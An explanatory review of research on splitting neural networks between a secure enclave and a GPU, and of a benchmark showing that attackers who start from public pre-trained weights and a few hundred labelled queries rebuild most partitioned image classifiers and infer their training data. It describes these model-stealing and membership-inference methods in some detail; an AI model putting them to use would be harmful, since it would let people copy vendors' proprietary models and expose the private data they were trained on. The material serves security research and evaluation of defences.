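# Stealing neural networks that are split between a secure enclave and an ordinary GPU: what the experiments show

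## What is a shielded partition, and why was it thought to protect a model?

A shielded partition is meant to let a device's owner use a proprietary neural network without being able to copy it. Part of the network runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose code and data the owner and operating system cannot read. The rest runs on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), in memory that the owner can read. Research papers call this TEE-shielded DNN (deep neural network) partition, or TSDP.

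Models are split between an enclave and a GPU because an enclave is secure but too slow to run the whole network well, and a GPU is faster but doesn't protect what it runs. The split makes sense if only a small piece of the network is worth stealing, so that the enclave can hold that piece while the GPU does most of the arithmetic. Designers have disagreed about which piece that is, and some have much better evidence than others that the rest is safe to expose.

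### Why the model sits on the customer's device

Many vendors keep their networks on a server and answer requests over the internet. Others run them on the user's own device, and the usual reasons are that answers come faster, the connection carries less traffic, and sensitive data, which health and finance rules often restrict, can stay on the device. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) give these reasons in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers on the security of such networks. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defences in the review concern intellectual property, which gives a rough idea of how much researchers worry about theft.

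The drawback is that the vendor loses control of the model. *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier survey of mobile apps in which 41% of the models were stored unencrypted in the app package. Encrypting the file gives limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it, and an attacker who controls the operating system can then copy it from memory. In the same survey, 54% of the apps that used machine learning relied on the GPU for speed, so giving up the GPU to protect the model would be a large sacrifice for them.

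### What there is to steal

A neural network turns an input, say the pixels of a photograph, into an answer by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list coming in, y is the list going out, W and b are the layer's weights, and f is a simple fixed function. Training consists of adjusting the weights until the answers come out right. The number, type and size of the layers make up the architecture, and anyone who has the architecture and all the weights has the network.

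The Wx step is linear, which means that doubling x doubles the result, and the result for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate results. Convolutions, which slide small filters across an image, are linear in the same sense. The function f is non-linear, and its most common form, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The linear layers account for nearly all of the weights and running time. In MobileNets, a family of small image networks, Sun and colleagues put their share at about 95% of the weights and 99% of the running time. The last step of an image classifier converts the scores for the possible classes into probabilities, known as confidence scores, and the class with the highest one becomes the predicted label.

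Language models have the same components in a different order. Most are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which lets the representation of one word draw on those of other words, and a small feed-forward network of linear layers with a non-linear function between them.

Few vendors train a model from scratch. Most download a public model, which someone else has trained on a large general dataset and released for free, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own data. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than starting from random weights, and it usually leaves most weights close to their original values. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a lighter form of fine-tuning in which the vendor freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million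 weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536.

The resulting proprietary network is the victim model, and an attacker may want to copy its ability or learn about its training data. In model stealing, the attacker builds a surrogate model that performs the victim's task, either by copying weights or by training on the victim's answers. The usual measure of success is the surrogate's accuracy on test examples. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given example, such as a patient's scan or a photograph of a face, was in the victim's training data. This works because networks tend to respond slightly differently to examples they were trained on.

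### Why not put the whole network in the enclave

The two enclaves that appear most often in this literature are Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Arm's TrustZone. SGX protects a region inside an ordinary program's memory. TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a Normal World, where Android and the apps run, and a Secure World, which has its own tiny operating system. Remote attestation lets a vendor check that the right code is running in a genuine enclave before sending it any secrets.

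Phone makers designed TrustZone systems to guard things like encryption keys, so they reserve little memory for them. On the development board that Sun and colleagues used, trusted programs shared 14 MB, while AlexNet, an image network from 2012, takes up 242 MB. SGX offers more memory, but *Serdab* (Elgamal and Nahrstedt, 2020) gives its limit as 128 MB, beyond which the processor must encrypt pages and move them to ordinary memory and back.

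Speed is the larger obstacle, since these enclaves run on the CPU and cannot use the GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that puts the slowdown from running everything in the enclave at up to 50 times. *SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) measured a whole-enclave system and found it up to 36.1 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Slowdowns of this size are too great for a camera that needs an answer several times a second.

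Some GPUs have their own enclaves. Nvidia's Hopper generation offers a confidential computing mode, but a Hopper H100 cost about $30,000 in June 2024, against less than $2,000 for a consumer RTX 4090 without the feature, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). On phones, the obstacle is partly software. According to *ASGARD* (2025), a paper from the NDSS security symposium, existing designs that keep all the computation inside TrustZone either run only on the central processor or need substantial changes to closed-source software to use an accelerator. So for the devices that most customers own, the practical question has been how little of a model can be shielded while still protecting it.

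### The attacker and the security goal

Zhang and colleagues set out the assumptions that later work has mostly followed. The attacker owns the device, or has taken over its operating system, and can read every weight and intermediate result outside the enclave. The attacker knows the architecture or can work it out with existing techniques, and can download public models. The attacker can also query the victim model, but the number of queries must be less than 1% of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small pictures with 50,000 training images, that means fewer than 500 queries. The assumptions exclude attacks that extract secrets from timing or memory-access patterns, and physical attacks such as tampering with the chip's voltage.

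Zhang and colleagues also assume that the device returns only a predicted label and keeps the confidence scores inside the enclave. To check whether this was realistic, they examined 24 popular Android apps covering eight kinds of task and found that all showed users only the label.

The security goal is that an attacker who reads the exposed weights, those outside the enclave, should do no better than one who sees only the predicted labels. The partition should therefore reduce a white-box attack, in which the attacker can look inside the network, to a black-box one, in which the attacker can only query it. This would make the model harder to steal, since Zhang and colleagues say that black-box stealing typically takes tens of thousands of queries and still gives an inaccurate copy. The goal doesn't include preventing leakage through the labels themselves, because even a fully shielded network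 has to answer its user.

A partition's security is measured against two baselines. The black-box baseline is the attack's accuracy when the whole model is in the enclave and only labels come out. The no-shield baseline is its accuracy when every weight is readable, so the attacker can copy the model outright. The attacker has the public model in both cases, so any improvement over the black-box baseline comes from the exposed weights. Zhang and colleagues count a partition as adequate when the attack's accuracy is within a small tolerance of the black-box baseline. They report relative accuracy, which is the attack's accuracy divided by that baseline. A value of 1.00 means that the exposed weights don't make the attack more accurate.

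Suppose an attack reaches 20% accuracy against a fully shielded model (the black-box baseline), 90% against an unshielded one and 55% against a partition. The relative accuracy is 55 / 20 = 2.75. The recovered share of the gap between the two baselines is (55 − 20) / (90 − 20), or one half. The share is easier to compare across datasets, because relative accuracy depends heavily on how low the black-box accuracy is.

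This standard is empirical, so it is only as demanding as the attack used in the test. The same partition can look perfect against a weak attack and fail against a stronger one. Some designers aimed for a stronger guarantee. Sun and colleagues wanted an attacker to learn nothing about the model beyond what its answers reveal, apart from some facts about the architecture. Shen and colleagues borrowed the idea of semantic security from cryptography, under which an attacker with limited computing power cannot derive significant information about the original weights from their disguised versions. Whether the experiments in those papers could support such claims is a separate question.

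### Five ways to divide a network

For their 2023 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected 15 papers that split networks between an enclave and a GPU. They excluded five because three could not defend against model stealing, one needed two enclaves that check each other, and one lost too much accuracy. They sorted the other ten into five families and chose one representative from each. A toy network shows how the families differ. Its four layers are, in order, a convolution (Conv1), a ReLU (ReLU1), a second convolution (Conv2) and a second ReLU (ReLU2).

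| Family | Representative | What the enclave holds in the toy network | Setting used in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep layers | DarkneTZ | Conv2 and ReLU2 | The last (classification) layer |
| Shallow layers | Serdab | Conv1 and ReLU1 | The first four layers |
| Large-magnitude weights | Magnitude | The largest weights of each convolution, and both ReLUs | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values |
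| Intermediate layers | SOTER | ReLU1 and Conv2, picked at random | 20% of layers; a secret number multiplies the weights of the others |
| Non-linear layers | ShadowNet | ReLU1 and ReLU2 | All ReLU layers; the convolutions are outside, scrambled |

With a deep-layer partition, a photograph passes through Conv1 and ReLU1 on the GPU, then crosses into the enclave once for the final steps. A shallow-layer partition runs in the opposite order, from enclave to GPU. With ShadowNet, the data has to cross back and forth because every convolution is on one side and every ReLU is on the other. These crossings take time and expose intermediate results to an attacker.

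Zhang and colleagues say that they took the settings from the original papers, which is broadly right, though it needs a qualification for Serdab. What was tested in those papers is a separate question, and the answer is surprising for several of the five.

### DarkneTZ: the last layer and the training data

Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020), in *DarkneTZ*, aimed to stop membership inference. They built on the finding that the early layers of image networks learn general features, such as colours, that carry over between tasks, while the last layers learn features specific to the task. In earlier attacks, the last layer had also revealed the most membership information. Together, these findings suggested hiding the last layer.

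They used a strong attacker for that purpose. It could feed an image to the network and record the activations (the outputs of each layer), the final answer, the loss (a number for how wrong the answer was) and the gradients (how the loss would change if each weight changed). A second neural network learned from these recordings to tell members from non-members. To train it, the attacker had half of the victim's training images, marked as members, and half of the test images. Mo and colleagues ran the attack on three image networks, each trained on CIFAR-100 and on a cut-down version of the ImageNet photo collection.

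The attack's precision is the fraction of images it labels as training data that really are training data, and guessing gives about 50%. On CIFAR-100 without protection, precision was 84.7% for AlexNet, 71.5% for VGG-7 and 88.3% for a deep residual network. With the last layer in TrustZone, it fell to between 50.5% and 51.1%. Hiding the first layers instead made no significant difference. On the ImageNet subset, precision was only 54% to 57% even without protection. The difference between the datasets probably has to do with memorisation. AlexNet scored 97.0% on its CIFAR-100 training images and 43.9% on new ones, and membership inference exploits this kind of gap.

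Shielding only the last layer also seemed the right choice because it slowed the network very little. It added about 3% to processor time when the network was answering queries, whereas filling the enclave with as many layers as it could hold raised the time for a single inference up to tenfold.

But the paper contains no test of model stealing. Mo and colleagues suggest that the design should also weaken other attacks that rely on the model's outputs, without trying any. Their attack network examined the readable layers as they stood, and the paper describes no attempt to train a substitute for the hidden one, which is the obvious next step for someone who wants a working copy. The finding about general and specific layers even helps a thief, because public models offer plenty of early layers that carry over between tasks, and a last layer is small enough to be among the easier parts to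 retrain.

### Serdab: a defence of something else

Serdab is the strangest of the five to include, because it was designed to protect a customer's footage rather than the model. Elgamal and Nahrstedt were worried about home-security cameras whose owners send video to a cloud company for analysis, and they treated that company as the adversary. The first layers of an image network produce outputs that still look like the original picture, so these layers run in the enclave. The outputs of deeper layers no longer resemble the picture, so those layers can run on an ordinary processor.

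Elgamal and Nahrstedt showed ten people the intermediate outputs of five networks and asked them to name the object. Everyone succeeded when the output was larger than 110 by 110 pixels, and accuracy collapsed somewhere below 20 by 20. They concluded that layers should stay in the enclave until the output shrinks below 20 by 20 pixels. The phrase "the first four layers" comes from their illustration of the idea, which uses a network called GoogLeNet. The rule itself gives a different cut for every network. GoogLeNet's output falls below the threshold after about 80% of its running time, and AlexNet's after less than half.

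None of this bears on whether someone could steal the model. The experiments used public networks, downloaded with weights already trained on ImageNet, so they contained nothing proprietary. Shen and colleagues noted in 2022 that Serdab protects users' data but does not address model confidentiality. Zhang and colleagues excluded three other systems from their benchmark because those systems could not defend against stealing, and by that criterion they arguably should have excluded Serdab too. The benchmark's Serdab column can fairly be read as a test of shielding the first few layers, but not as refuting a claim made in the Serdab paper.

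### Magnitude and SOTER: hiding pieces throughout the network

Magnitude, which appeared in 2022, takes the weights with the largest absolute values from every layer and puts them in the enclave along with the ReLUs. Setting a large weight to zero disturbs a layer's output more than setting a small one to zero, so a thief who lacks the largest 1% should be left with a badly damaged network. Zhang and colleagues report that this held in Magnitude's own experiments against what the benchmark calls "naive adversaries", who did not start their copy from a pre-trained model or use public data. The argument has a similar limit, because it assumes that the missing weights are zero or random. It gives little reason to expect the same damage when a thief has good guesses for them.

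SOTER chooses at random which operations to shield. By default, each suitable operation in the network has an 80% chance of going to the GPU and otherwise stays in the enclave. The first two operations always stay in the enclave. Before a layer leaves, the enclave multiplies its weights by a secret number, which it later divides out of the result. SOTER's designers, Shen and colleagues, wanted to protect the weights themselves and, unlike the designers of DarkneTZ and Serdab, ran a model-stealing attack.

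Shen and colleagues attacked two models, the image classifier VGG19 and a transformer for translation. The attacker sent synthetic inputs to the victim model and trained a substitute on its outputs, with queries limited to 10% of the number of training samples. They repeated the attack on several systems while varying the share of the network on the GPU. Against AegisDNN, which leaves its exposed layers in plain form, the substitute improved greatly as more layers moved to the GPU. Against SOTER, it did about as poorly as against a model kept entirely in the enclave.

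The AegisDNN comparison is a useful control because it shows that the attack could exploit readable weights when there were any. The attacker also had a generous budget, more than ten times what Zhang and colleagues later allowed, but a weak starting point. For VGG19, the attacker used a smaller relative, VGG13, as the substitute and set every unknown weight at random. A public VGG19 trained on ImageNet, the image dataset used in the experiments, was free to download.

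Shen and colleagues had a hint of how useful public weights could be to an attacker. One of their comparison systems, eNNclave, avoids exposing private layers by replacing them with layers from public models. They mention this as a defect because it lowered accuracy on VGG19 by about 1% to 5.5%. But if a vendor can replace a good part of the network with public weights and lose so little accuracy, a thief who is missing part of a network might do something similar.

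### ShadowNet: a proof, a conjecture and one small network

ShadowNet keeps the non-linear layers, which need little computation, in the enclave and sends the linear layers, which need much more, to the GPU. It first applies weight obfuscation, which scrambles the linear layers' weights with fast, reversible operations so that the GPU can still compute with them and the enclave can undo the effect. Sun and colleagues built it for TrustZone and measured running times 61% to 221% longer than for the unprotected network. The 2020 preprint covers four image networks, and the published *ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers a partly different set of five.

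The preprint offers the most formal security argument of the five families. For any scrambled layer there are many original layers that could have produced it, and Sun and colleagues call the collection of these candidates the feasible set. Their theorem states that an attacker who has watched everything outside the enclave must regard any two candidates in the set as equally likely to be the true weights. From this they move to a conjecture, namely that stealing a model protected by ShadowNet takes about as many queries as stealing it through its answers alone. (The formula they print, that one number of queries is of the order of the other, is strictly an upper bound on the attacker's effort. The text around it makes clear that they mean the attacker saves nothing.)

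The theorem assumes that the attacker had no reason to prefer one candidate over another before looking, because otherwise the candidates would not be equally likely afterwards. That may be roughly true for a network trained from random weights, but it is false for a fine-tuned one. A fine-tuned network's true weights are probably close to those of a public model, so a candidate that resembles the public weights is far more plausible than one that resembles noise. A large feasible set then gives much less protection.

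Sun and colleagues support the conjecture with a weight count and an experiment. In their worked example, a block of the original network has 1,984 weights to learn, while an attacker who reuses the scrambled convolution and tries to learn the missing parts around it has to learn 5,120. Stealing the block this way would therefore be harder than training it from scratch. The experiment used a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker copied the scrambled weights into a new network, froze them and trained everything else. The copy learned more slowly than the victim had and ended up performing worse than a control whose frozen weights were random.

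That is decent evidence that using the scrambled weights as they are doesn't work. It doesn't show whether an attacker could unscramble them first. To do that, the attacker would need some idea of what the original weights looked like, and the experiment provided none.

### Starting from a public model

According to Li and colleagues, designers of shielded partitions commonly retrained a copy from the exposed part, found that it did about as well as one from a black-box attack, and concluded that the exposed part was safe. This account slightly overstates the evidence in the original papers. It fits SOTER well and ShadowNet loosely, but it doesn't fit DarkneTZ, whose evidence concerns only membership, or Serdab, whose evidence concerns pictures of people's driveways.

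The tests all assume an attacker with no public pre-trained model to start from. This assumption matters most when the attacker can make few queries. A few hundred labelled answers cannot teach a network with millions of random weights very much, so an attacker who starts from random weights will look harmless under almost any partition. An attacker who starts from the public model that the victim fine-tuned already has early layers that detect edges and textures, and needs the labels only to adapt the network to the victim's task. This attacker can also replace most of the public weights with the victim's fine-tuned weights from the exposed part, and use the public weights for the part hidden in the enclave.

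In 2020, designers had reasons to overlook an attacker who starts from the public model on which the victim's network was built. They could reasonably assume that a company had trained its proprietary network from scratch at great expense, in which case no such public model exists. Serdab's purpose gave no reason to consider theft at all. But pre-trained networks were already common in research, and Mo and colleagues downloaded six to time their system. By 2023 fine-tuning from a public model was common practice, and Zhang and colleagues argued that any realistic attacker would have the same public model. When they gave their attacker that model and tested all five representative partitions, each leaked far more than the labels alone.

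## How does an attacker rebuild the model, and how much accuracy comes back?

An attacker rebuilds a partitioned model by filling in the hidden part with public weights, then correcting the result using a small number of the original model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested this on five representative partitions in a benchmark posted in October 2023 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. In most cases, the rebuilt model was almost as accurate as an outright copy.

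The conference paper's main table covers 12 combinations of network and dataset. In November 2024 Li and colleagues, largely the same team, extended it to 20 with eight from that paper's appendix. The text and the tables disagree in places. In the conference paper's introduction, the most successful attack averages 3.92 times the black-box baseline, but in the table the average is 4.28. The tables are safer to use because readers can check the averages against the individual results.

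### The victims

The 20 victims are image classifiers of five designs. AlexNet is the oldest and simplest. VGG16 and VGG19 are deep stacks of convolutions, and ResNet18 and ResNet34 add shortcuts that carry data past some layers. The number in a name is the number of layers. Zhang and colleagues started every network from public weights and fine-tuned it on one of four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same size and have 10 and 100 classes. STL10 has pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. UTKFace has about 22,000 usable photographs of faces, which the networks sort into four racial groups.

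The stealing experiments fine-tuned the victim models heavily, with 100 passes over the training data and large weight adjustments at the start. This matters because the attack relies on the victim's weights staying fairly close to the public ones, which a short, gentle fine-tuning would have made almost certain.

### From public weights to a working copy

The attack has three phases. The first two build the surrogate model, and the last uses it to look for training data.

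In the first phase, the attacker works out the victim model's architecture from the exposed part and the device's outputs, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture. The attacker then copies the exposed weights into the public model, which keeps its own weights only where the enclave hides the victim's.

This is the only phase that Zhang and colleagues could not automate, because each partition exposes something different. The attacker copies whole layers from DarkneTZ, Serdab and SOTER, and individual weights from Magnitude. ShadowNet scrambles the convolutions it exposes, so the attacker must unscramble them before copying, and can do this using the public model as a guide.

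In the second phase, the attacker sends pictures to the device, records the label returned for each, and trains the surrogate on these pairs. Zhang and colleagues used the code of Knockoff Nets, a 2019 method for copying a model from its outputs. The limit of 1% of the training data allows fewer than 200 queries for UTKFace and fewer than five labelled pictures per class for CIFAR-100.

The black-box attacker goes through the same two phases but has no exposed weights to copy.

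### One victim in detail

ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is a fairly typical case. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy on test pictures, the two measures derived from it, and the surrogate's fidelity. Fidelity is the percentage of test pictures on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong.

| Protection | Accuracy | Relative accuracy | Recovered share of the gap | Fidelity |
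|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave (black-box) | 15.41% | 1.00 | 0% | 15.49% |
| DarkneTZ | 70.11% | 4.55 | 83% | 75.72% |
| Magnitude | 74.84% | 4.86 | 90% | 81.29% |
| Serdab | 78.01% | 5.06 | 95% | 88.49% |
| ShadowNet | 78.51% | 5.09 | 95% | 92.42% |
| SOTER | 79.28% | 5.14 | 96% | 86.92% |
| No shield | 81.63% | 5.30 | 100% | 95.40% |

For DarkneTZ, the relative accuracy is 70.11 / 15.41 = 4.55. The recovered share of the gap is

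(70.11 − 15.41) / (81.63 − 15.41) = 54.70 / 66.22, or about 83%.

DarkneTZ protected the model best of the five partitions here, lowering the attacker's accuracy by 11.5 percentage points out of a possible 66. The other four lowered it by between 2 and 7 points.

Accuracy and fidelity rank the surrogates a little differently. The surrogate built against SOTER is slightly more accurate than the one built against ShadowNet, but the ShadowNet surrogate agrees with the victim more often and repeats more of its mistakes.

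The no-shield figures apparently don't come from exact copies of the trained victim network. An exact copy would agree with the victim on every picture, but the no-shield copy agrees on only 95.40%, and its accuracy is 1.7 points above the 79.94% that both papers give for the victim. Differences of a point or two in these tables therefore mean little.

An attacker can also use a surrogate to work out how to fool the original. Adversarial examples are pictures with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a classifier answer wrongly, and they are much easier to make with a readable model than with a hidden one. Zhang and colleagues made them on each surrogate, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of its range, and then showed them to the victim. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, at least 99.7% of the examples made on the surrogates for DarkneTZ, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet succeeded.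 The black-box surrogate managed 26%. (The Serdab figures in this part of the appendix are identical to its fidelity figures for all 20 victims, which must be a copying error.)

### Why so few labels are enough

Fewer than 500 labels can bring a surrogate to 70% or 80% accuracy on a task with 100 classes, while the same budget gets the black-box attacker to 15%. The reason for this gap depends on which part of the network is missing.

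With DarkneTZ, the attacker is missing the last layer. In ResNet18, this layer turns 512 numbers into 100 class scores, using 51,300 of the model's roughly 11 million weights. The attacker has to learn it from labelled pictures, because the public model's last layer scores the classes of a different dataset. But the victim's earlier layers, which produce the 512 numbers, are in the GPU's memory. Fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled pictures has already done the difficult part of the learning by adjusting those layers so that pictures of the same class produce similar numbers. A few labelled examples of each class are therefore enough to show roughly what numbers that class produces.

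If this account is right, DarkneTZ should resist the attack best on datasets with many classes and few labels for each, and it does. For all five networks, the attack recovered a smaller share of the gap on CIFAR-100 than on any of the other three datasets. The share was 67% to 89% on CIFAR-100 and averaged 98% on STL10, which has only ten classes.

Serdab hides the early layers of the network and leaves the deeper ones, which hold most of the task-specific learning, exposed. The attacker hardly needs the labels to rebuild the hidden layers, because their general features carry over from the public model.

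Magnitude and SOTER remove pieces from throughout the network. Public weights are good substitutes for the missing ones as long as fine-tuning hasn't moved the weights far, and the benchmark has some indirect evidence that it hadn't. When Zhang and colleagues unscrambled ShadowNet's convolutions, they matched each recovered filter with the most similar filter in the same layer of the public model, which placed more than 95% of them correctly. So even after 100 rounds of training, almost every filter was still closer to its own public original than to any other filter in that layer.

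The starting weights seem to matter more than the number of queries. In Shen and colleagues' own test of SOTER, an attacker with a far larger query budget but random starting weights did about as poorly as a black-box attacker. In the benchmark, the attack on SOTER recovered between 92% and 100% of the gap on all four VGG19 victims. The two experiments used different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but the datasets alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

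Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the vendor dividing the network after training it on private data, as happens in all five designs. By then, training has changed weights throughout the network, so any part the vendor exposes contains something learned from that data. On this view, hiding a different small part wouldn't solve the problem.

### Results for all 20 victims

The result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is typical. The next table summarises the attacks on all 20 victims. Li and colleagues report the average relative accuracies, and the recovered shares are calculated here from their individual results.

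| Protection | Average relative accuracy | Median recovered share | Lowest recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 4.27 | 94% | 67% |
| Serdab | 4.10 | 94% | 24% |
| Magnitude | 3.85 | 91% | −1% |
| SOTER | 4.20 | 91% | 25% |
| ShadowNet | 4.56 | 99% | 34% |
| No shield | 4.57 | 100% | 100% |

On average, attacks on the partitions were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 4.57 times with no shield. Of the 100 attacks (five partitions for each of 20 victims), 85 recovered at least 80% of the gap between black-box and no-shield accuracy. Ten slightly exceeded the no-shield accuracy, probably because of noise like that seen with ResNet18.

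The extended table's average for ShadowNet looks wrong. The individual results average 4.39, not 4.56. The conference paper's figure is also too high (its 12 results average 3.98, not 4.28). The other averages in the extended table are correct to within rounding. ShadowNet is still the weakest of the five, but it is not quite as close to having no shield as the published average suggests.

The averages also mix victims with very different black-box scores. Against DarkneTZ, the attack on VGG19 recovered 97% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and practically all of it on UTKFace, so the two victims were about equally exposed. Its relative accuracy was still much higher on CIFAR-10 (8.29) than on UTKFace (1.95), because the black-box attacker scored only 11% on CIFAR-10 but 46% on UTKFace, and no surrogate can be much more than twice as accurate as a 46% baseline. A better black-box attack might raise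 these baselines, which would change every ratio in the table.

The ranking of the five partitions isn't very informative. SOTER had the lowest average in the 12-case table, and Magnitude has the lowest in the 20-case table, but only because of ResNet34. Without the four ResNet34 victims, Magnitude's average would be 4.19, slightly higher than SOTER's. The medians, which a few unusual results don't change much, are between 91% and 99% for all five partitions.

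Zhang and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the existing partitions protect a model about as well as no shield. That is a fair description of typical model-stealing attacks, but not of the few that worked poorly.

### The attacks that failed

Seven of the 100 attacks recovered less than half of the gap.

| Victim | Protection | Attack accuracy | Black-box | No shield | Recovered share |
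|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, STL10 | SOTER | 37.60% | 15.26% | 76.55% | 36% |
| AlexNet, STL10 | ShadowNet | 35.98% | 15.26% | 76.55% | 34% |
| AlexNet, UTKFace | SOTER | 58.86% | 48.62% | 90.01% | 25% |
| ResNet18, UTKFace | Magnitude | 64.99% | 45.41% | 90.78% | 43% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Serdab | 30.88% | 12.07% | 91.05% | 24% |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | Magnitude | 14.31% | 12.07% | 91.05% | 3% |
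| ResNet34, UTKFace | Magnitude | 45.87% | 46.16% | 87.65% | −1% |

In the last two cases, Magnitude reduced the attacker's accuracy to the black-box level or within about two points of it, as a partition is supposed to do. Both papers state that even the least successful attack on each victim did much better than the black-box baseline. That is true of the original 12 victims, but it no longer holds with the ResNet34 results, which Li and colleagues added before repeating the statement.

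Neither paper explains these failures. Li and colleagues only remark that results can vary between larger and smaller versions of the same architecture. The averages they quote for ResNet34 also don't match their table. For example, they give 3.47 as the relative accuracy of the attack on DarkneTZ, but the four results in the table average 4.38.

These failures may mean that the partitions protect some networks on some tasks, or that the training of a few surrogates went wrong. The second explanation seems more likely to me for most of the failures, and the benchmark's other experiments give some support for it.

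ShadowNet's oddest result is with AlexNet on STL10, where the unscrambled surrogate agreed with the victim on 38% of test pictures. With the same network and scrambling, it agreed on every test picture in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A shortage of queries doesn't explain the difference, since the attack on DarkneTZ reached 75% on the same STL10 victim.

The membership experiments, from the third phase of the attack, support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt all 20 pairs again and measured how much more accurate each surrogate was on the victim's training pictures than on new ones. A surrogate that had learned almost nothing would show almost no difference. In all seven failed cases, the difference was within about two percentage points of the unshielded model's. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, for instance, it was 15.9 points for Magnitude and 15.4 with no shield. So the same partitions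 of the same networks yielded working surrogates the second time. This isn't proof, because the victims in these experiments were trained with a different procedure.

SOTER's two failures with AlexNet may be due to chance. SOTER picks its hidden layers at random, and AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so much depends on which ones are placed in the enclave. Repeating the attacks with different random choices would show whether chance was the cause, but the tables give only one figure for each attack and no measure of variation.

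### Finding the training data

In the third phase, the attacker uses the surrogate for membership inference. The device keeps its confidence scores in the enclave, but the attacker can read everything in the surrogate, including the scores it produces. If the surrogate contains enough of the victim's weights, it also tends to be more confident about the victim's training pictures.

Zhang and colleagues took the attack from ML-Doctor, a public suite of privacy tests. They divided each dataset into four parts. The vendor used one to train the victim and another to test it, and the attacker received the other two. With those, the attacker trained a separate network, so it knew which pictures that network had been trained on. It then trained a simple classifier to tell these pictures, called members, from non-members by the network's confidence scores. Finally, it applied the classifier to the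 surrogate's scores for the pictures whose membership it wanted to infer. Half were members of the victim's training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The set-up favours the attacker in two ways. The attacker has far more pictures of the right kind than the query limit suggests. The victim models had also memorised their training data almost perfectly. ResNet18 classified 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures correctly, but 61.69% of new ones. A vendor who tried to prevent memorisation would probably leak less, with or without a partition.

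The table below shows averages over the 20 victims. The accuracy gap in the last column is the difference between the surrogate's accuracy on the victim's training pictures and its accuracy on new ones.

| Protection | Average attack accuracy | Relative accuracy | Recovered share of the gap | Average accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave (black-box) | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0 points |
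| SOTER | 57.9% | 1.16 | 42% | 22.0 points |
| Magnitude | 62.4% | 1.25 | 67% | 22.0 points |
| DarkneTZ | 64.0% | 1.28 | 75% | 21.7 points |
| Serdab | 66.0% | 1.32 | 86% | 21.6 points |
| ShadowNet | 68.4% | 1.36 | 99% | 20.9 points |
| No shield | 68.5% | 1.37 | 100% | 21.0 points |

The relative accuracies of 1.16 to 1.36 are on a smaller scale than the figures for model stealing, because guessing already gives 50% and even an attacker with the whole model reaches only 1.37. Against that limit, four of the five partitions leaked at least two thirds of what an attacker could learn.

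The DarkneTZ result matters most because DarkneTZ was designed to prevent membership inference. In the original tests by Mo and colleagues, hiding the last layer made the attack no better than guessing. In the benchmark, the attack on ResNet18 with CIFAR-100 was right 81.10% of the time, against 82.75% with no shield. The two results are compatible because only the benchmark's attacker trained a replacement for the missing layer and read its confidence scores. The replacement let the attacker use information about members that the exposed layers already contained.

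SOTER appears to do much better. It had the lowest attack accuracy of the five partitions for 13 of the 20 victims, and for a few of them the attack did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to SOTER hiding 20% of the layers, which also makes it slower than the others.

The accuracy gaps suggest a less flattering explanation. Take VGG16 on CIFAR-100, where the attack on SOTER was right only 50.10% of the time. The surrogate in that case was 41 percentage points more accurate on the victim's training pictures than on new ones, so it clearly did carry information about which pictures were members. An attacker who knows the correct label of each picture could use a very simple rule, and call a picture a member whenever the surrogate classifies it correctly. When half the pictures are members, this rule is right with probability

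½ × (accuracy on members) + ½ × (1 − accuracy on non-members) = ½ + ½ × (accuracy gap).

With a gap of 41.2 points, the rule would be right 70.6% of the time. Over all 20 victims, it would be right about 61% of the time against SOTER and 60.5% of the time with no shield. SOTER's advantage therefore seems to come from disturbing the confidence scores that this particular classifier relied on, and it would give almost no protection against an attacker who ignored them.

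## Would shielding more of the model, or all of it, stop the attack?

Shielding the whole model would stop the attack by definition, because the attacker would then have only the labels. Shielding more of the model, but not all of it, helped surprisingly little. In four of the five designs, Li and colleagues enlarged the shielded part until model stealing fell to the black-box level. This required the enclave to do, on average, between 82% and 97% of the network's arithmetic, so a vendor would gain little by leaving the rest unshielded.

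Some designers have since looked for a better way to choose which weights to hide, so that hiding a small part of the model is enough. Others bring the accelerator (a GPU or the neural processing unit (NPU) in a phone chip) inside the protected area, so that hiding the whole model no longer makes it slow.

### The cheapest safe setting

The attacks in the benchmark's main tables used the settings that the original designers recommended. A vendor can make most of these designs stricter. DarkneTZ can hide the last five layers instead of the last one, Serdab can hide more early layers, Magnitude can hide 30% of the weights instead of 1%, and SOTER can keep more layers back. Only ShadowNet has no such setting. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the cheapest setting that was still safe:

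C* = arg min Cost(C), subject to |Risk(C) − Risk(black-box)| < Δ

Here C is a setting, Risk(C) is the attack's accuracy against it, and Δ is the tolerance. C* is the setting with the lowest cost among those whose risk is within the tolerance of the black-box baseline. (Li and colleagues call the two functions Security and Utility, although a higher value of either is worse.)

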